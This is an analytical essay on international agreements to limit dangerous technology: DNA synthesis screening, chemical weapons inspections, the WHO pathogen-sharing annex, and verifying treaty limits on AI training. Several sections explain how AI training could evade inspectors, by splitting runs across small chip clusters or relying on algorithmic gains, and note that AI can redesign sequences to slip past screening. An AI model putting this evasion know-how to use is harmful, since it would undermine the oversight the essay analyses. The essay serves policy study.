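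ChinaTalk estimates that firms that screen voluntarily account for roughly 80 percent of global capacity, but an attacker needs only one small supplier that does not screen. Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, counts companies rather than capacity. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) lists its targets for 2030, which include having more than 80 percent of suppliers screen and 90 percent of them correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

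Reporting dangerous orders may matter as much as refusing them. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of suppliers screen orders and that nine in ten of those would catch a given dangerous order. A supplier chosen at random then has a 72 percent chance of stopping it. If suppliers only refuse, an attacker who tries three at random has about a 63 percent chance that at least one will fill the order. If they also report what they refuse, the authorities have a 72 percent chance of learning about the first attempt.

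The example assumes that the attacker doesn't know which suppliers screen. Sentinel Bio wants to preserve that uncertainty, so one of its targets is to keep public disclosures from revealing the suppliers with weak screening. Under an international agreement, governments would want to know whether suppliers in other countries were complying, so they would probably have to exchange that information in confidence.

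AI also makes it harder to tell which orders are dangerous. Gammack warns that AI can redesign a sequence to keep a harmful function but no longer resemble anything in the databases. Screening by resemblance would then fail where AI had contributed most to the design.

FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes a June 2026 open letter in which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined scientists and DNA companies in asking Congress to make screening mandatory. Their agreement is notable, but screening costs AI developers very little, and the DNA companies that already screen want their competitors to have the same expense.

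The White House issued a binding policy on DNA screening on November 5, 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that recipients of federal life sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology has verified, check its customers and report suspicious orders. Violators can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. It does not cover privately funded buyers, although bills in both houses of Congress would require screening more widely.

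Here one government has committed to regulating its own grantees, without promising anything to other countries. China, home to about 34 percent of the world's DNA suppliers, had no mandatory national screening when ChinaTalk's article appeared. ChinaTalk proposed that the two governments put screening on the agenda of their AI talks, since neither has a strong reason to oppose it.

Screening may spread without an agreement. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes similar initiatives in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt American rules. A Chinese company that wanted to sell to federally funded laboratories would then screen for commercial reasons, whatever the Chinese government thought about the danger. But a supplier with no such customers would have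 no such reason to screen, and an attacker would look for a supplier like that.

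## Verification, division of gains and number of parties

Governments that agree on which DNA orders are dangerous still need to know whether suppliers abroad refuse them. Any limit on a dangerous technology requires similar checks. Even after governments understand a harm and have described it clearly, they may be unable to verify each other's compliance, agree on how to divide the benefits, or bring in the countries whose participation is needed.

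### What chemical weapons inspectors found and missed

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and created a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague. Each party declares any weapons it holds, the plants that made them, and the civilian factories that work with certain chemicals. OPCW inspectors watched governments destroy their declared weapons, and they still visit selected chemical plants every year. They usually give two to five days' notice and check that each plant makes what its owner reported.

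A party that suspects another of a violation can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours, so the accused state has no veto. The accused state must give the inspectors some access, but it can negotiate how much they see.

This system has worked well for weapons that governments admitted to having. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents between them, and inspectors confirmed in July 2023 that the last of these had been destroyed.

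Inspectors have been less successful at finding weapons that governments hid. Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004 and declared a stock of mustard gas, but Muammar Gaddafi's government hid hundreds of shells filled with it. The OPCW learned of them only when a new government reported them in 2011. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, yet OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018. In September 2017 inspectors confirmed that Russia had destroyed its declared stockpile. The Novichok attack in Salisbury came less than six months later, and Britain blamed Russia.

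Routine verification under the Chemical Weapons Convention helped to expose gaps in Syria's declaration. Inspectors found traces of undeclared nerve agents in samples from declared sites, and they spent a decade listing what Syria's account left out. But no government demanded a challenge inspection of another in the convention's first 25 years. An inspection that finds nothing can make a guilty state look innocent, and the accused state may demand one in return. Scholefield and colleagues cite the power of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) to carry out challenge inspections as a precedent for inspecting AI developers and data centres, but it is a precedent only for granting inspectors that right, since governments did not use it in those 25 years.

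### What inspectors could check in AI

A large AI training run is in some ways easier to find than a biological weapons programme, which can start from a vial in a freezer, because the run needs thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make. Scholefield and colleagues rank ways of finding and checking these chips by feasibility, with customs and financial records first, followed by remote sensing (satellite and infrared images, or data on electricity use), inspections, and devices built into the chips.

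*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that the suppliers of other data centre components could help reveal a hidden site. Inspectors could also check a building's design, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does, to make sure it has no concealed rooms full of chips. Cameras could show whether anyone later removed chips or tampered with them.

Once inspectors find the chips in a data centre, they still have to determine whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers (inference). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that a government that controls the building could make the two hard to tell apart. One proposed remedy is to limit how fast the chips can exchange data, since large training runs need much faster connections than inference does. The paper describes this as promising and feasible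 with existing technology, but with numerous drawbacks.

Small sites are harder to deal with, because a developer could split one large run among many of them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ operations, and would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the training limit. Ten sets of 16 chips working together could reach it in about ten weeks, if the links between them caused no delay. Whistleblowers and records of who has owned each chip could still expose such a scheme, according to *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. Checks on AI chips would be of little use if developers learned to train models on thousands of ordinary consumer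 devices.

Better algorithms are the hardest thing to check, because a new training method can fit in a short file or in a researcher's memory. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below the 10²² threshold at which their treaty starts to monitor training.

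They would therefore also ban some AI research, and check compliance through intelligence work, whistleblowers and interviews with researchers. They think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But Biopreparat had a workforce of that size, and other governments still learned little about it until a defector came forward.

Most of these methods are unproven for verifying limits on AI training. Customs agencies and intelligence services already trace other sensitive goods, and nuclear inspectors have used cameras and design checks for decades, but rival governments have no agreement limiting AI training under which to test the methods. Chip-based methods are the least mature. Scher and colleagues say remote attestation, in which a chip reports on its own use, is at an early stage, and they would start with inspectors who have continuous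 physical access. Scholefield and colleagues note that owners might have to modify or retire chips already in use.

### How verification changes the odds

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a tamper-resistant processor that could prove to outsiders what the chip had done and restrict what it could do next. Rivals who didn't trust each other's designs could each supply one of two processors, and the device would lock if the processors' outputs differed.

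If factory inspectors closely examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices. The same calculation gives only about a 10 percent chance if 100 devices were compromised. Aarne and Petrie therefore want several layers of checks, especially since a thief might need only one compromised device to steal a powerful model.

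They use a simple model to ask when such a system would be good enough. Two equal states have an agreement that is worth 1 to each of them. Either can secretly break it to get ahead, and once the other finds out, both race. Winning the race is worth *W*, while losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. If *p* is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and *q* is the chance that the first cheater wins if it does not, then cheating pays only when

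*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* > 1.

Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for *W* and 10 percent for *p*. A state should then cheat only if it thinks *q* is above 0.74, which means odds of winning of nearly three to one. Verification lowers *q* because a cheater who is found out early has little time to build a lead. With immediate detection, *q* is close to 0.5 and cheating is worth only about 0.68, compared with 1.35 if the cheater were sure to win.

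Imperfect checks may therefore be enough. Suppose a cheater has a 55 percent chance of winning if inspectors catch it early and a 90 percent chance if they don't. Inspectors then need to catch only about 46 percent of violations early to deter cheating. Governments that wanted the biological weapons protocol in 2001 argued that it did not have to catch every violator, and this result supports them. But the result depends heavily on the value of winning, *W*. If *W* is 2 instead of 1.5, inspectors have to catch more than 98 percent of violations early.

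Both suggested values are rough. The 10 percent risk draws on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median answer was at least a 5 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. Aarne and Petrie raise this to 10 percent because the survey did not assume an uncontrolled race. The value of 1.5 is a judgement about how much states want to dominate.

The model also gives defeat the same value as catastrophe, although Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. If defeat were worth 0.3 instead of 0, the odds at which cheating becomes worthwhile would fall from 0.74 to 0.68.

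The paper also misstates the risk above which cheating is never worthwhile, however good the odds. It gives this threshold as 1/*W*, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/*W*. When *W* is 1.5, the threshold is 33 percent instead of 67 percent. A shared belief in a high risk could therefore make up for weak verification at a lower level of perceived risk than the paper implies.

Verification that only detects violations leaves each state with many chips that it could immediately use for forbidden training if the agreement collapsed. Chips that block forbidden training avoid this danger, but a state that bypassed the block could pull far ahead while its rival's chips remained restricted.

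The same inequality helps show whether a state would join at all. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 from racing, so it would turn down an agreement worth 1, even with perfect verification. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the state behind could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader. The two would then have to bargain over how to divide the gains.

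### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 in response to COVID-19, but they still cannot sign it. Infobae's *La OMS destaca "avances" en las negociaciones* (2026) explains that signature and ratification depend on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them. Despite its title, KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes an agreement that governments have only adopted. It reports that they secured the votes by postponing the annex, the most contentious part.

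The dispute is over the terms on which countries that detect a new virus share samples and genetic sequences, which companies use to make vaccines, drugs and tests. Richer countries want scientists everywhere to have the sequences quickly and freely. In January 2020 Chinese researchers put the coronavirus genome in a public database, which helped companies develop vaccines fast. Rich countries then bought enough vaccine to cover their populations several times over, so poorer countries want a guarantee that if they share a virus, they will get the products made from it.

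Wealthy countries have agreed that 20 percent of the vaccines made in a pandemic emergency should go to WHO, according to KBIA. The dispute is now over how to make companies deliver them. Some governments want a database open only to users who register and sign a contract with WHO. Opponents say this would slow research when speed matters most.

James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a nonprofit, proposes a compromise in which anyone could use the data, but a company would have to sign a contract before selling the resulting product in a given country. Sangeeta Shashikant of the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries, replies that a company could refuse to sign once it had the data. Poorer countries provide their data first, so they have the most bargaining power before they share it.

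*Pandemic Talks Consider Two Opposing Models for Pathogen Sharing* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that African governments backed a "federated" model at the seventh round of talks in July 2026, while the European Union and its allies backed a "hybrid" one. Under the African model, states or regions would keep control of their samples and data. A manufacturer would need one agreement with a country or regional hub for access and another with WHO on sharing benefits, according to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*.

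The South Centre's *Towards an Operative Pathogen ABS System* (2026), a brief from an organisation of developing countries, goes further by proposing that countries have no duty to share until a minimum number of manufacturers have signed up.

The ninth round ended in Geneva on November 13, 2026, without a finished annex. Negotiators reported significant progress on access and benefits, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). They planned further sessions in January, February and March, and aimed to finish before the World Health Assembly of May 2027, after failing to finish before the May 2026 Assembly.

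The definition of the harm is also incomplete. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September negotiators were still discussing what counts as a "pathogen with pandemic potential", including whether to list examples and whether to exclude influenza. Even a perfect list of pathogens would not settle who gets the vaccines.

Rich and poorer countries disagree about what each side should have to promise, and when. All of them fear a pandemic, but poorer countries also fear being last in the queue for treatment, a danger that rich countries don't face. One could argue that these governments therefore lack a fully shared understanding, and that having one would be enough for agreement. But explaining the poorer countries' fear more clearly would not resolve the dispute, because rich countries already know about it and have offered vaccines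 in response.

The United States, which has left WHO, is offering health aid to individual countries in exchange for pathogen data. African governments said they wanted to share this data only through the global system but were under pressure to accept American deals, according to Health Policy Watch's *African Countries Affirm Support for Multilateral Pandemic Agreement* (2025). If enough of them accept, the United States will get much of what the annex offers without taking on its duties, and other rich countries may wonder why they should give more.

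### Sharing AI and chips

Countries without advanced AI would face a similar exchange under an AI treaty. They would give up the right to build the most capable systems, or accept inspections, and the leading countries would promise them access to AI in return. Scher and colleagues propose offering infrastructure for permitted uses. Scholefield and colleagues think shared benefits and trade are the most promising incentives, and discuss a scheme in which certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones.

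Most of these countries would have less bargaining power in talks on AI than they do in the pandemic talks. A country with a new virus has something that drug companies need immediately, but few countries have anything that AI developers can't do without. The exceptions include the Netherlands, which makes essential chip-making machines, and Taiwan, which produces most of the world's advanced chips.

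Chips are also a riskier reward than vaccines, because a country could use a shipment of advanced chips to train a forbidden model, whereas nobody can use a vaccine to break the Pandemic Agreement. If Washington relaxed its chip export controls in return for Chinese limits on AI, it would make those limits easier to break.

Chips with built-in restrictions might ease this problem, since the seller could supply computing power while blocking some uses of it. But Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit flaws in the licensing mechanism to restrict another's chips in unexpected ways. The buyer would then depend on the seller's goodwill. UA.News reports that Indonesia, speaking for a group of countries in the pandemic talks, said they did not want to depend on charity. These countries would probably say the same about AI and demand binding contracts before accepting any limits.

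### A few powers or every state

A simple calculation supports Lewis's advice to start AI negotiations with a few major powers. If every party had to consent and each had an independent 95 percent chance of doing so, the chance of agreement would be about 90 percent with two parties, 18 percent with 33, and 0.1 percent with 128, the number of parties to the convention that deals with autonomous weapons.

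The example exaggerates the problem, because governments often follow their allies and exchange concessions. Voting rules matter as well as the number of parties. Nearly every state belongs to the Montreal Protocol, yet the parties can tighten its limits without unanimity.

The best argument for universal membership is that a small group cannot control a harm that outsiders can cause. This argument is strong for biology, because an attacker can order DNA from a country that doesn't require screening, and a new virus can emerge almost anywhere.

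The number of parties needed is less of an obstacle for advanced AI at first, because only a few countries are near the frontier. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before the next competitor reached the same point. On those estimates, two parties could start an agreement but could not maintain a long-term limit on their own.

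An agreement can therefore begin with Lewis's approach and move to universal membership later. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1967, other governments negotiated changes, and about 190 states eventually joined. Scher and colleagues similarly propose that the United States and China form an executive council and later admit others.

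However, states that join later may see the rules as serving those who wrote them. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it regards as unfair to countries without nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues propose letting members sanction states outside the agreement and, as a last resort, disrupt those states' AI projects. A government that had no part in writing the rules would have good reason to resent such measures.

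Lewis's refusal to treat company executives as the equals of states seems right for decisions about national security, but negotiators would need the companies' help. When governments were drafting the Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical manufacturers helped them test inspection procedures in real plants, and the American industry supported the treaty. American drug companies opposed routine visits under the biological weapons protocol, which made it easier for their government to reject the protocol.

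AI companies control the logs, models and data centres that inspectors would want to see. Scholefield and colleagues propose requiring cloud providers to identify their customers and report how much computing power each one used. Governments can impose such duties through national law without the companies' consent.

Finke (2026) warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that companies would also have a strong incentive to meet any formal condition for lifting the limits, whether or not the danger had passed. However, Finke notes that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the 2026 World Economic Forum that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible.

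### What proposed AI treaties ask governments to believe

The treaties that researchers have proposed for advanced AI require very different beliefs about the danger.

| Proposal | What governments need to believe | Main limit | When it loosens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scholefield and colleagues | Some large models may be too dangerous to develop, and public testers can identify them | Testers can have a model's development paused | When testers judge the model's risk acceptable |
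| Scher and colleagues | Even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, and nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe | No training above 10²⁴ operations, and no research towards superintelligence | After years of proven safety research, possibly decades from now |
| Finke | AI is about as dangerous as nuclear war seemed in the 1960s, but would also bring large economic gains | A cap on training computation | After five years, on conditions the parties agree in the meantime |

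The conditional treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues requires the least of its parties. A government could join because it feared terrorists, unreliable systems or loss of control, since any of these could justify a pause. But the government would have to trust the tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the government, has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. The parties would also have to agree on which models to test. Earlier proposals set computation thresholds ranging from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and Scholefield and colleagues leave the choice to government safety institutes.

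Scholefield and colleagues expect that people may respond only to concrete harm, so they want countries to set up incident reporting first. The United States and China agreed on an incident channel after the break-ins of 2026, which fits that expectation.

Scher and colleagues ask for far more. Their limit would forbid training another model on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They argue that governments might support a halt for reasons other than extinction risk, such as concern about mass unemployment or war. But a government mainly worried about jobs could tax AI or restrict its use, and would be unlikely to accept interviews with its scientists and a halt that might last for decades. The full treaty probably requires a belief in extinction risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese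 government was worried enough in mid-2025, and suggest starting with transparency measures.

Finke assumes that the necessary belief already exists and that NATO's members and China have signed, and asks how the agreement would end. As evidence that they would see AI as comparable to nuclear war, he cites a statement to that effect signed by leading AI figures in the United States and China. The statement is evidence of what experts believe, not of what governments believe. Finke adds that governments willing to negotiate such an agreement would probably share the experts' view, but they might also negotiate to slow a rival or win concessions.

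Finke's most useful point is that governments have to agree on why they are limiting AI before they can write criteria for ending the agreement altogether. A breakthrough in controlling AI systems might satisfy a government that feared losing control of them, but not one that feared mass unemployment. Governments could therefore enter an agreement for different reasons and discover only later that they could not agree on when to relax it. Finke surveyed earlier treaties on weapons and the environment and found none with specific criteria for ending them altogether. An AI treaty needs such criteria more than most because its parties would give up economic growth every year.

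Finke would give the parties five years to settle this and have a new organisation propose the conditions. If they failed, they could agree to extend the treaty by two years or let it end. A party that wants to resume racing would therefore have a reason to reject every proposal.

A party could also withdraw on four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances, such as a country outside the treaty catching up. Finke chose four months because no one has built a data centre for the most advanced AI in less time. With so little warning, each party would have reason to keep chips and staff ready for a race, and its rivals could easily mistake those preparations for cheating.
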